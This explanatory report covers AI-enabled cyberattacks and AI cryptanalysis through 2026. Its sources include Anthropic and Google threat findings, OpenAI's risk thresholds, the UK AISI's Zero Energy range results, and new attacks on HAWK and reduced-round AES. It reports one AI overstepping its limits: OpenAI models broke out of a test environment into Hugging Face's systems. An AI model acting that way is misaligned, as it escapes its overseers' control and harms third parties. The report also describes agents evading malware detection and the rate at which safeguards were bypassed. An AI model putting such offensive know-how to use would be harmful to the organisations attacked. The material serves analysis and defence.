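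Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared the espionage group with other attackers. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. The group received the highest possible risk score, 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to the way it got an AI agent to link ordinary techniques into a whole operation.

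All 13,873 actions in the study fitted existing ATT&CK categories. This is only weak evidence against the worry that AI will lead to new kinds of attack, because the categories are so broad. For example, "exploitation of remote services" would cover attacks that use a new class of flaw as well as those that use an old one.

### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

In the second case, several criminal groups planned to exploit a flaw in many systems at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes their exploit, a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. Two-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone.

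The flaw was a logic error. A developer had written an exception that relied on something the code should have checked. Errors like this are hard to find automatically because the program doesn't crash and each line appears to work. Google argues that language models are good at spotting them because a model can infer what the developer intended and detect that the exception defeats it. But this kind of mistake is old, and by the test in the first section the exploit was not a new class of attack.

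Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The script contained many tutorial-style comments, detailed help menus and an invented severity score, all typical of code written by a language model. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code.

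It is unclear whether anyone used the exploit in an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group refers in its summary to a criminal "using" it, but also says that the criminals planned a mass attack that Google's discovery may have prevented. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the two worked together to disrupt the plan.

The exploit only worked for an attacker who already had a valid username and password, but criminals buy and sell stolen passwords in bulk. A major purpose of two-factor authentication is to make those passwords useless.

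The attack could have had many more victims than the espionage campaign, but it may have had none. Nothing is known about how much time AI saved the criminals. Google calls them prominent, so they might have obtained the exploit without AI. The case mainly shows that criminals, as well as researchers and states, had begun to use AI to obtain zero-day exploits.

### Familiar weaknesses and some exceptions

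Researchers who have looked at more cases have mostly found familiar methods. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) that the campaigns observed so far had exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They added that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security, but for this they cite an analysis from November 2025, which is older than most of the evidence now available.

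Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used standard methods, such as stealing passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched devices, and none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, so a new class of attack should have been more likely to appear there than in a random sample. However, Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and none of these hacking cases involved its most capable ones, Mythos and Fable. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what attackers would do with the best models.

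Some attackers used AI to find or exploit unpublished flaws. A group in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates had Claude search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own lab. It also developed exploits for several kinds of network equipment and tried to break into governments' equipment of the same kinds.

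In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the way WordPress reinstalls itself. The flaw was a race condition, another long-known class of mistake, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. The exploit gave the attacker an administrator account on at least four websites without a password. This happened around the same time as Google's discovery, so the first AI-developed zero-day exploit that Google identified may not have been the first overall.

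The clearest exception came in November 2026. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit a flaw in MONAI Label, a medical imaging tool, and take full control of a university server. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the agents succeeded after a day of failed attempts to break in. Cairn, a free security-testing tool, directed the agents.

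No patched release existed when The Hacker News first reported the flaw. One was available by 25 November, according to Bailey (2026) in *CVE-2026-133968 AI Agent Zero-Day, Drupal, Rackspace*. CISA had also added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

This case counts against Woodward and Rogoyski's claim about sound security, because the flaw had no patch and so patching could not have protected the server. It is much less relevant to the worry about new kinds of attack. Agents that can find a zero-day after other methods fail are dangerous even if they only find flaws of known classes.

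Attackers have also reduced the human role. In the 2025 campaign, a person approved the move from scouting to exploitation. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google has since found an AI framework that exploits flaws without any human input. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were already using it in real operations. The framework exploited flaws that already had patches, so the attacks were new only in how little human work they needed.

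### How quickly attackers move, and how often they get in

If AI is making attacks much easier, the total number of intrusions should eventually rise. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which draws on what the security firm sees on its customers' systems, found that overall intrusion activity rose by only about 4% in the year to June 2026. But attackers were quick to exploit flaws that had a public demonstration exploit. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed of these flaws took place within 48 hours of the demonstration's release.

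The 88% is a share of observed exploitation, not the share of published flaws that attackers exploit within two days. Attackers never exploit most flaws. CrowdStrike also doesn't make clear whether it counted every attempt or only the first one against each flaw.

Some early activity is harmless. In April 2026 a researcher published an exploit for CopyFail, a Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. About 94% of the related events that CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours came from people testing the public code. If the 88% includes tests like these, it overstates how quickly attackers move.

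Some attackers do exploit flaws within a day of disclosure. A group linked to Belarus used CopyFail against a Ukrainian government body just over 20 hours after the flaw became public. In December 2025, two groups linked to China began exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, within 24 hours of its disclosure.

CrowdStrike says this pattern predates the widespread use of advanced AI to find flaws, so AI does not account for all of the speed. However, CrowdStrike expects AI to shorten the delay further.

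The 4% figure needs even more care, because comparing it with the 27% increase in the previous year's edition could misleadingly suggest that growth had almost stopped. CrowdStrike used to count only intrusions in which a person was actively working inside the victim's network, and it now includes automated attacks as well. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) therefore warns against putting the two figures on one chart.

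Adding automated attacks should raise the total, so if CrowdStrike compared its new, wider count with the previous year's narrower one, hands-on intrusions grew by less than 4% and may have fallen. If it recounted the previous year on the new basis, 4% is a fair estimate of growth, but that figure doesn't show whether growth slowed.

The period also started nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so most of it can't show the effect of models that strong. It ended before PHP2Shell, though PHP2Shell would have added far more attempts than intrusions.

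One intrusion can also harm many victims. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that compromised more than 300 shared software components in one day in May 2026, putting anyone who installed them at risk. The harm from attacks could therefore rise a lot even if the number of intrusions stays about the same.

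CrowdStrike gives several larger growth figures, but each measures something narrower than total attacks.

| Increase | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 89% in 2025 | Activity by attackers who use AI. This can rise just because existing attackers adopt AI. |
| 42% from 2024 to 2025 | Exploitation of zero-days. Google's count rose by only about 15%. |
| Doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 | Intrusions that start with a deceptive phone call to an employee. |
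| 15-fold in six months | Monthly attempts to trick people into authorising an attacker's login on a genuine sign-in page. |

The two fastest-growing methods in the table rely on deceiving people and do not need a software flaw.

### Saxe's argument that exploits don't cause attacks

The popularity of those methods fits the security researcher Joshua Saxe's argument in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*. He responds to people who expected Mythos Preview to cause a huge increase in attacks. They assumed that if AI's ability to find flaws grew exponentially, attacks would too.

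Saxe objects that attackers want money, information or some other result and choose the easiest way to get it, rather than attacking just because a technology lets them. Most can already get what they want through phishing, reused passwords and publicly known flaws, so a better supply of new flaws does little for them.

Saxe's main evidence is how earlier predictions about AI turned out. Convincing chatbots, synthetic voices and deepfakes are now almost free and need no special skill. He argues that if more capability automatically led to more attacks, these tools should already have caused a flood of scams and misinformation, but attackers have adopted them only gradually. Using a new exploit against a real target takes more skill and infrastructure than expanding a phishing business, so he expects gradual adoption there too. He also expects cultural and organisational barriers to slow attackers.

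Many criminals may also be limited by their ability to make money from a break-in. Someone has to sell the stolen data, negotiate a ransom or launder the payment. An attacker who can already break into more companies than they can extort gains little from another exploit.

The evidence from earlier AI tools is open to dispute. A reader of Saxe's essay pointed out that losses in US internet crime data rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, a nearly fivefold increase, or about 38% a year. This suggests that change has been less gradual than Saxe describes, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible. The period began almost three years before ChatGPT was released, and losses can grow because each victim loses more. It is also unclear whether AI caused the doubling in deceptive phone calls, since CrowdStrike emphasises how persuasive a human caller can be, not synthetic voices.

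A better test of Saxe's argument may be coming, because exploits are becoming cheap. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million to produce 948 working exploits, or less than $1,300 each. These exploits only help someone who already has access to a machine, so an intrusion also requires other steps. But if attackers gain similar tools and the number of serious intrusions barely changes, Saxe will have been right about what was limiting them.

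### AI can relieve the other limits too

Saxe's forecast of gradual change depends on the other obstacles staying in place. Anthropic has found that AI is already reducing some of them, particularly the shortage of skilled people. The French-speaking hacktivist worked alone but went after 42 targets and broke into at least 14. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

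Among the accounts they studied, Guru and colleagues found that the share of attackers at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The risk score reflects how much AI helped the attacker. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, which suggests that AI can help unskilled attackers about as much as skilled ones.

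AI can also build and maintain infrastructure. A Russian espionage group used it to register web addresses, set up servers and send phishing emails. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer recognised it. Other attackers stole companies' access keys for AI services and ran their attacks at the victims' expense.

Making money is harder to automate. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole. But Anthropic argues that AI makes attacks cheaper without changing the possible payoff much, so smaller targets become worth attacking. If that is right, attacks could become much more common even if criminals get no better at making money from them.

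This evidence weakens Saxe's forecast more than his explanation. Most of these attackers used stolen passwords and other ordinary methods, as he would predict. Anthropic agrees with him that commentators pay too much attention to AI-written exploits, and sees a greater danger in AI speeding up every stage of an attack. Attacks could therefore increase greatly without a large increase in the use of new exploits.

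States also have different incentives from criminals. A spy agency doesn't need to sell what it steals, and a military may want only to cause damage, as with NotPetya. These organisations already have skilled staff and infrastructure, and many of their targets are hardened systems that simple phishing may not get into. For them, a shortage of flaws to exploit is more likely to be the main obstacle. Saxe allows for this, since he asks which groups of attackers the new models would help and makes his argument only about most attackers.

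An AI system with its own aims might not need money either. No documented case clearly involves one, but Woodward and Rogoyski describe how OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while pursuing their assigned task. Nobody had intended that attack, so studying human attackers' motives would not have predicted it.

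## OpenAI's risk thresholds and the UK's hardest test network

OpenAI has rated its Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety policy. A model can qualify for that rating in two ways, and neither requires a new class of attack. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two Astra models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI described their work as original security research, but the models had some advantages that a real attacker might not have.

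### How OpenAI defines High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets levels of model capability at which the company must add safeguards, whether or not anyone has misused the model. It addresses severe harm, meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

Under OpenAI's general definitions, a High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The cybersecurity definitions don't follow this apparent distinction between scale and novelty.

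| Level | What the model can do | Worry |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Scale |
| High | Automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Scale |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human help | Mainly scale |
| Critical | Plan and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal | Partly novelty |

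Both abilities at the High level are examples of removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, and OpenAI says its concern is a greater volume of existing attacks. The framework joins the two abilities at each level with "or", so a model needs only one to reach that level.

The first Critical ability is mainly about scale because all of those zero-days could be ordinary memory-safety flaws. The model would be so dangerous because it could find them in many well-defended systems without waiting for a human expert.

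The second definition sounds more like the worry about new kinds of attack, but a strategy can be novel without using a new class of attack. OpenAI's examples of novel operations use new zero-days or new methods of controlling hacked machines. A new zero-day may be only on the lowest rung of the novelty ladder, and a new plan made of known steps is on the third. A model could therefore meet both Critical definitions without reaching the fourth rung.

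OpenAI also uses "new" broadly when it decides which risks to track. It counts an outcome as "net new" if attackers could not previously have achieved it at the same scale or cost. A familiar attack can therefore become a new risk just by getting cheaper, much as in the survey by Thapa and colleagues.

Conversely, a model could contribute to a new attack class without being rated Critical. Suppose it helped an expert discover a new attack class comparable to Spectre, but the expert had to turn the idea into an attack. The model would have found one flaw rather than zero-days in many systems, and it would not have carried out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI's Critical level for biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, but its Critical level for cybersecurity has no equivalent.

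*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, makes a related objection to the High level. It points out that AI could greatly help human hackers before it automates their work. It also says the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". OpenAI has now put Astra above that threshold, which shows how fast models have improved.

The framework's text dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it. The definition of Critical still seems to be in use. OpenAI repeated both parts of it almost word for word that month, and AISI judged the Astra models against the second part in December.

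### What a Critical rating leaves out

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, then unreleased, and it later confirmed that rating. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* gives both parts of the definition of Critical, but the summary under its headline mentions only the first. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that Astra can find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems.

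The public evidence for that is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI's test provides more support for the second part of the definition, which is about novel strategies.

Knowing which part of a threshold a model has met would help defenders decide what to do. If a model can find huge numbers of ordinary flaws, software makers most need to find and fix them faster. If it can plan an unfamiliar route through a network, a company also needs people who can notice an intruder that no existing rule describes. Neither measure would be enough against a new class of attack.

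Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, whichever part of the threshold the model meets. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

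Other companies have set their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm. That could include the case of the expert and the next Spectre, because the model doesn't have to act alone. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold, but listed cyber operations as a capability that needed further investigation. Neither policy separated new classes of attack from larger numbers of familiar attacks. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 versions are only a rough guide to current practice.

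### A network with no planted way in

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself. In its earlier ranges, AISI deliberately left a weak route for the model to find. One of these was The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

The new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

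*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the network was hardened. The corporate, management and research departments had separate Windows account systems, so control of one should not have given an attacker control of the others. Administrators used a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. The network signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines monitored for malicious activity.

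The models started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no login details for the company's systems. AISI gave them one goal, to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, and did not tell them how.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
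| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect. Comparing the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range would also be a mistake, because building a network and breaking into it are different jobs. AISI did not report how long human attackers would have taken.

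The perfect score is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. But every run was against the same network, so the score is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on other networks.

### What made the test easier

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what they could do rather than what OpenAI lets the public do with them. With safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through Astra's safeguards. A whole attack would require many such requests, which would give OpenAI more chances to notice and block the account.

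The models also had a head start because a mistake in the router's setup let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says they effectively began with the foothold of an attacker already inside the network. This is a realistic starting point, since many real attackers gain a foothold through phishing or a stolen password, but it means the test provides little evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

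The network had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system to investigate suspicious activity and shut the intruder out. The models could therefore spend hours on failed experiments that a real security team might have noticed. Irregular's results suggest that the lack of defenders matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on its tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as the older model's 51%.

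Some standard protections were also missing. AISI had turned off a set of Windows features that includes Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets, because they did not work well inside the simulation. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, on machines that lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Many companies are at least two months behind on updates, but a fully patched network might have been harder to take over.

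These conditions may help explain why Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets while AISI saw success in every completed run. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and the two groups may have used different standards. They may also have given the models different amounts of time.

The size of the network could have helped or hindered the models. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, ordinary users or forgotten old machines. A real company's network has more places to get lost but also more mistakes to exploit. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve them. That is a fair description of the models' abilities, but it doesn't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which may have security teams and may lack the router error that helped the models in this test.

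AISI says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the part about planning and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. The planning was impressive, but the models' head start weakens the claim that they carried out the attack from start to finish, since getting in is usually the first step. OpenAI gave the rating before AISI published its results, so the rating doesn't depend on this test alone.

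### What AISI means by original research

AISI says both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". In the technical report, which Zorz quotes, AISI explains that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

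This mostly describes how the models worked. A student who proves a known theorem without looking it up has done original work in one sense, but has not added to mathematics. Similarly, a model could discover by experiment a weakness that specialists already know about. The model would be doing research, and defenders would have good reason to worry about it, even if none of its findings were new.

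Some of the results may also have been new. Zorz writes that the models devised new techniques to get past obstacles, and they could not look up answers because they had no internet access. But they could have learned a great deal about Windows networks in training, and a technique that had not been seen before on one test range may be familiar to a professional attacker.

The absence of a planted route also doesn't mean that every weakness the models used was previously unknown. Even a carefully built network can contain a setting that nobody checked, as with the router error, which AISI had not meant to include.

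### Where the attack belongs on the ladder

It is safest to place the attack on the third rung of the novelty ladder, as a new way of chaining known steps. The models had to work out their own route through several layers of defence, and AISI regards the complete attack as new. If the models also used unpublished flaws, those would probably belong on the first or second rung, unless they broke an assumption that nobody knew about.

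There is no good evidence for the fourth rung, a new attack class. The working test is whether existing defences would have stopped the attack if the defenders had applied them everywhere and without error. Zero Energy did not meet that condition because it had missing updates, disabled Windows features and a router error. If the models succeeded again with all three fixed, lapses in ordinary defence would be harder to blame, but the models could still have exploited a new flaw of a known class.

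Using cryptography doesn't put the attack at the highest level either. Networks protect logins and traffic with cryptography, so an attacker needs to understand it to find mistakes in how a system applies it. Breaking the underlying mathematics would be a different and much larger achievement.

The models may have found something more novel that AISI kept private. A responsible institute would not publish a new way into Windows networks before Microsoft could fix it. But AISI has said openly that it was surprised by how quickly the models beat the range, and a new class of attack would have been an even bigger surprise. AISI hasn't mentioned one, which is weak evidence that the models didn't find one.

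### Why a new class may be unnecessary

A well-kept network is safe partly because attacking it takes a lot of skilled work. Its owners can't remove every flaw, so they add layers of security until an attack costs more than it is worth to most attackers. If a model can work out a new route on demand for $168, an attack becomes worthwhile to more of them, even if every step is of a known kind.

Attempts that are easy to repeat are especially damaging to layered defences. Suppose a network has five layers, and each attempt on a layer succeeds one time in ten. An attacker who gets only one attempt at each layer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through. An attacker who can keep trying at each layer until something works needs about 50 attempts on average. Real layers aren't this simple, but the example shows why they protect a network far better if somebody notices the early failures and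 throws the attacker out.

Differences between servers protected many websites from PHP2Shell. An agent that does its own research may also overcome this obstacle, because it can examine each network and develop a method that suits it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking 1,000 different networks would cost roughly $168,000, although AISI has not yet shown that the model would succeed on most of them.

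The attack on Zero Energy was more inventive than a flood of simple attacks but less novel than a completely new kind of attack, so it is easy to miss if those are the only two categories. It also makes the worry about scale more serious, because it suggests that large numbers of attacks need not be crude or limited to badly defended targets.

Attackers don't seem to have reached this point yet. The NCSC said on 24 November that none of the weaknesses exploited in recent AI-assisted attacks were "new or novel", Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. A week later, the agency responded to AISI's results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the first is about the tools attackers now use and the second is about what the best models can do without safeguards.

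Defenders have some advantages in this middle ground that they would lack against a new class of attack. An intruder who takes an unfamiliar route may still set off existing alarms by reading stored passwords or creating an administrator account. A company with access to a similar model could also attack its own network first and fix what the model finds. At $168 a run, it could afford to repeat this after every major change, though fixing the problems would still take people and time.

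## AI cryptanalysis: HAWK, AES, lattices and the undisclosed weaknesses

In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography as well as mistakes in the software that uses it. The attacks published so far threaten no system in use. But on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the affected algorithms. These weaknesses are the closest AI has publicly come to breaking a cryptographic assumption, the top rung of the novelty ladder.

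### Mistakes in code and weaknesses in mathematics

A cryptographic algorithm is a mathematical recipe for scrambling data or proving who sent it, and programmers write software that follows the recipe. If they make a mistake, an attacker may be able to get around sound mathematics until somebody patches the software. The flaws that Mythos Preview found in encryption libraries were of this kind, as were the twelve fixed in the January release of OpenSSL, a library that secures much of the internet's traffic. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), a startup called AISLE found all twelve, some of which dated from 1998.

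A weakness in the mathematics affects even software that implements it correctly. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secure connection and check each other's signatures, relies on problems that seem to require too much computation to solve, such as factoring very large numbers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains that for many schemes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve the underlying problem efficiently. But nobody knows for certain how hard the problem is. People believe it is hard largely because experts have tried to solve it for years and failed, so a new idea can always weaken that belief.

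AI can also speed up an attack without finding any weakness. Birch reports that AI coding agents helped factor an 862-bit number from a set of RSA challenges in September 2026, and an 896-bit number 16 days later. The agents rewrote an existing algorithm to run on many graphics chips. Real systems use 2,048-bit RSA keys, which are far harder to factor.

### What a security level measures

Cryptographers describe a scheme's strength by the number of operations the best known attack would need. Breaking a scheme with 64 bits of security takes about 2^64 operations, or roughly 18 quintillion, and each bit of security lost halves that number.

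Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on HAWK-256, the smallest version of the HAWK digital signature scheme. The attack cuts the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, or about 275 billion. This 26-bit reduction cuts the work by a factor of about 67 million. The new attack runs in a few hours. If it takes three hours, the old one would take about 23,000 years on the same computer.

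A group of 23,000 such computers could have finished the old attack in a year, so 64 bits was already too weak for serious use. A scheme with 256 bits could lose the same 26 bits with no practical effect, because 2^230 operations are still far beyond any computer. The number of operations an attack still needs therefore matters more than its speedup.

### HAWK's hidden symmetry

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone builds one large enough. Its designers entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where it reached the third round after two years of expert review.

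HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a simple lattice in disguise, and the secret key removes the disguise. Some lattices have extra symmetries, which are ways of moving the whole grid so that it lands exactly on itself. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not worked out whether finding one was feasible. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry and used it to shorten a systematic search for the key.

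Anthropic says the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half, so its designers would have to double the key size to restore its security. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, reports a smaller drop for HAWK-512, from its target of 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81. Even 2^81 operations is nearly nine trillion times what the attack on HAWK-256 needs. The attack is therefore practical only against HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers provided as a challenge for researchers.

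One Anthropic researcher worked on the attack with a team of AI agents. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The agents read the literature, ran experiments and wrote code to check the attack. Two agents investigated the key idea. One rejected it too early, but the other made it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

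The attack on HAWK was a better attack of a known type, not a new class. Searching a lattice systematically is a standard method, and the earlier proof had already shown what to look for. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack only extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He finds this especially concerning because it is the kind of work AI should be good at. If what an attack needs is already in the literature, a model that can read all of it and try many combinations has an advantage over a few busy specialists.

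HAWK's designers probably withdrew the scheme after July, but this is not certain. Anthropic called HAWK one of the remaining candidates in NIST's competition when it published the attack in July, and Birch wrote in October that the designers had confirmed the attack and withdrawn the scheme. Both can be right, since the withdrawal could have come between the two reports. Withdrawal would also make sense because HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and doubling the key size would remove much of that. However, Birch's source is a fact-check on another website, not an announcement from NIST or the designers.

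### Seven of AES's ten rounds

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used symmetric cipher, meaning a cipher in which both sides share the same secret key. It scrambles data by repeating the same operation in rounds. The most common version, AES-128, has 10 rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to find out how much security margin the full cipher has.

Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its kind on a 7-round version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800, depending on how one measures running time. The attack belongs to a long line of "meet-in-the-middle" attacks, which save time by calculating a huge table in advance and looking up partial results in it. Previously, the attacker had to try 256 possible values at one stage and look each one up. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker no longer has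 to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but the model found other savings that offset this.

The attack is still far from practical. It requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. It also covers three fewer rounds than the real cipher uses. The attack is clearly an improvement on a known type.

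At first the model made no attempt, on the grounds that AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on existing attacks. The Anthropic researcher had to keep prompting it to look for hard, original results, but gave it no technical hints. The model found the main idea after three days of work on 7-round AES and refined it over the next few days. This attack also cost about $100,000.

Checking the result took longer than finding it. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck for cryptography research, much as it has for software flaws. That would slow academics more than attackers, because anyone can test a practical attack by running it, which is also why the HAWK attack was much easier to verify.

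Less famous ciphers may be more vulnerable. Anthropic also described an attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. The best previous attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in about an hour on a desktop computer, but it doesn't work on the full cipher. The improvement is far larger than the one for AES, which fits Anthropic's suggestion that many ciphers have had too little scrutiny.

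### Which kinds of cryptography are most exposed

The cryptographers Green and Aumasson both think AI is more likely to make progress against public-key cryptography than against symmetric ciphers. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure to work, and an attacker may be able to exploit it, as happened with the symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Symmetric ciphers don't need such a structure, so their designers can deliberately make them messy.

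Mythos Preview sped up one attack on AES, but Aumasson considers it more significant that the model found nothing stronger. He argues that nearly all attacks on symmetric ciphers rely on finding a change in the input that makes some change in the output more or less likely than chance. Researchers have explored this approach so thoroughly that he thinks language models are unlikely to discover entirely new classes of attack.

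The part of this argument about structure is convincing, because even a more intelligent attacker can't find a hidden pattern in a cipher that has none. The part about thorough exploration is weaker, because it assumes that human researchers have looked in all the right places, and the worry about new kinds of attack is that they may have missed some. Processor designers had also studied processors for decades before Spectre was discovered. Still, years of failed attacks are evidence that a cipher is secure, and AES has had more of them than almost any other cipher.

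Green also thinks AI became good at cryptanalysis at a fortunate time. Companies and governments are already replacing older public-key cryptography with new schemes, and can find out which of the new schemes are weak before relying on them everywhere.

### A quantum attack on structured lattices

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic published a result on 30 November that affects, at least in theory, two of those new schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. NIST chose both as standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both use structured lattices, whose regular algebraic pattern keeps keys small and calculations fast. Unstructured lattices lack this pattern, so they are less efficient but may give attackers less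 to exploit.

Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, a term that describes how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. This table compares simple examples of three kinds of growth, using base-2 logarithms.

| Size of problem (n) | Polynomial: n^3 | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log n) | Exponential: 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
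| 16 | 2^12 | 2^16 | 2^16 |
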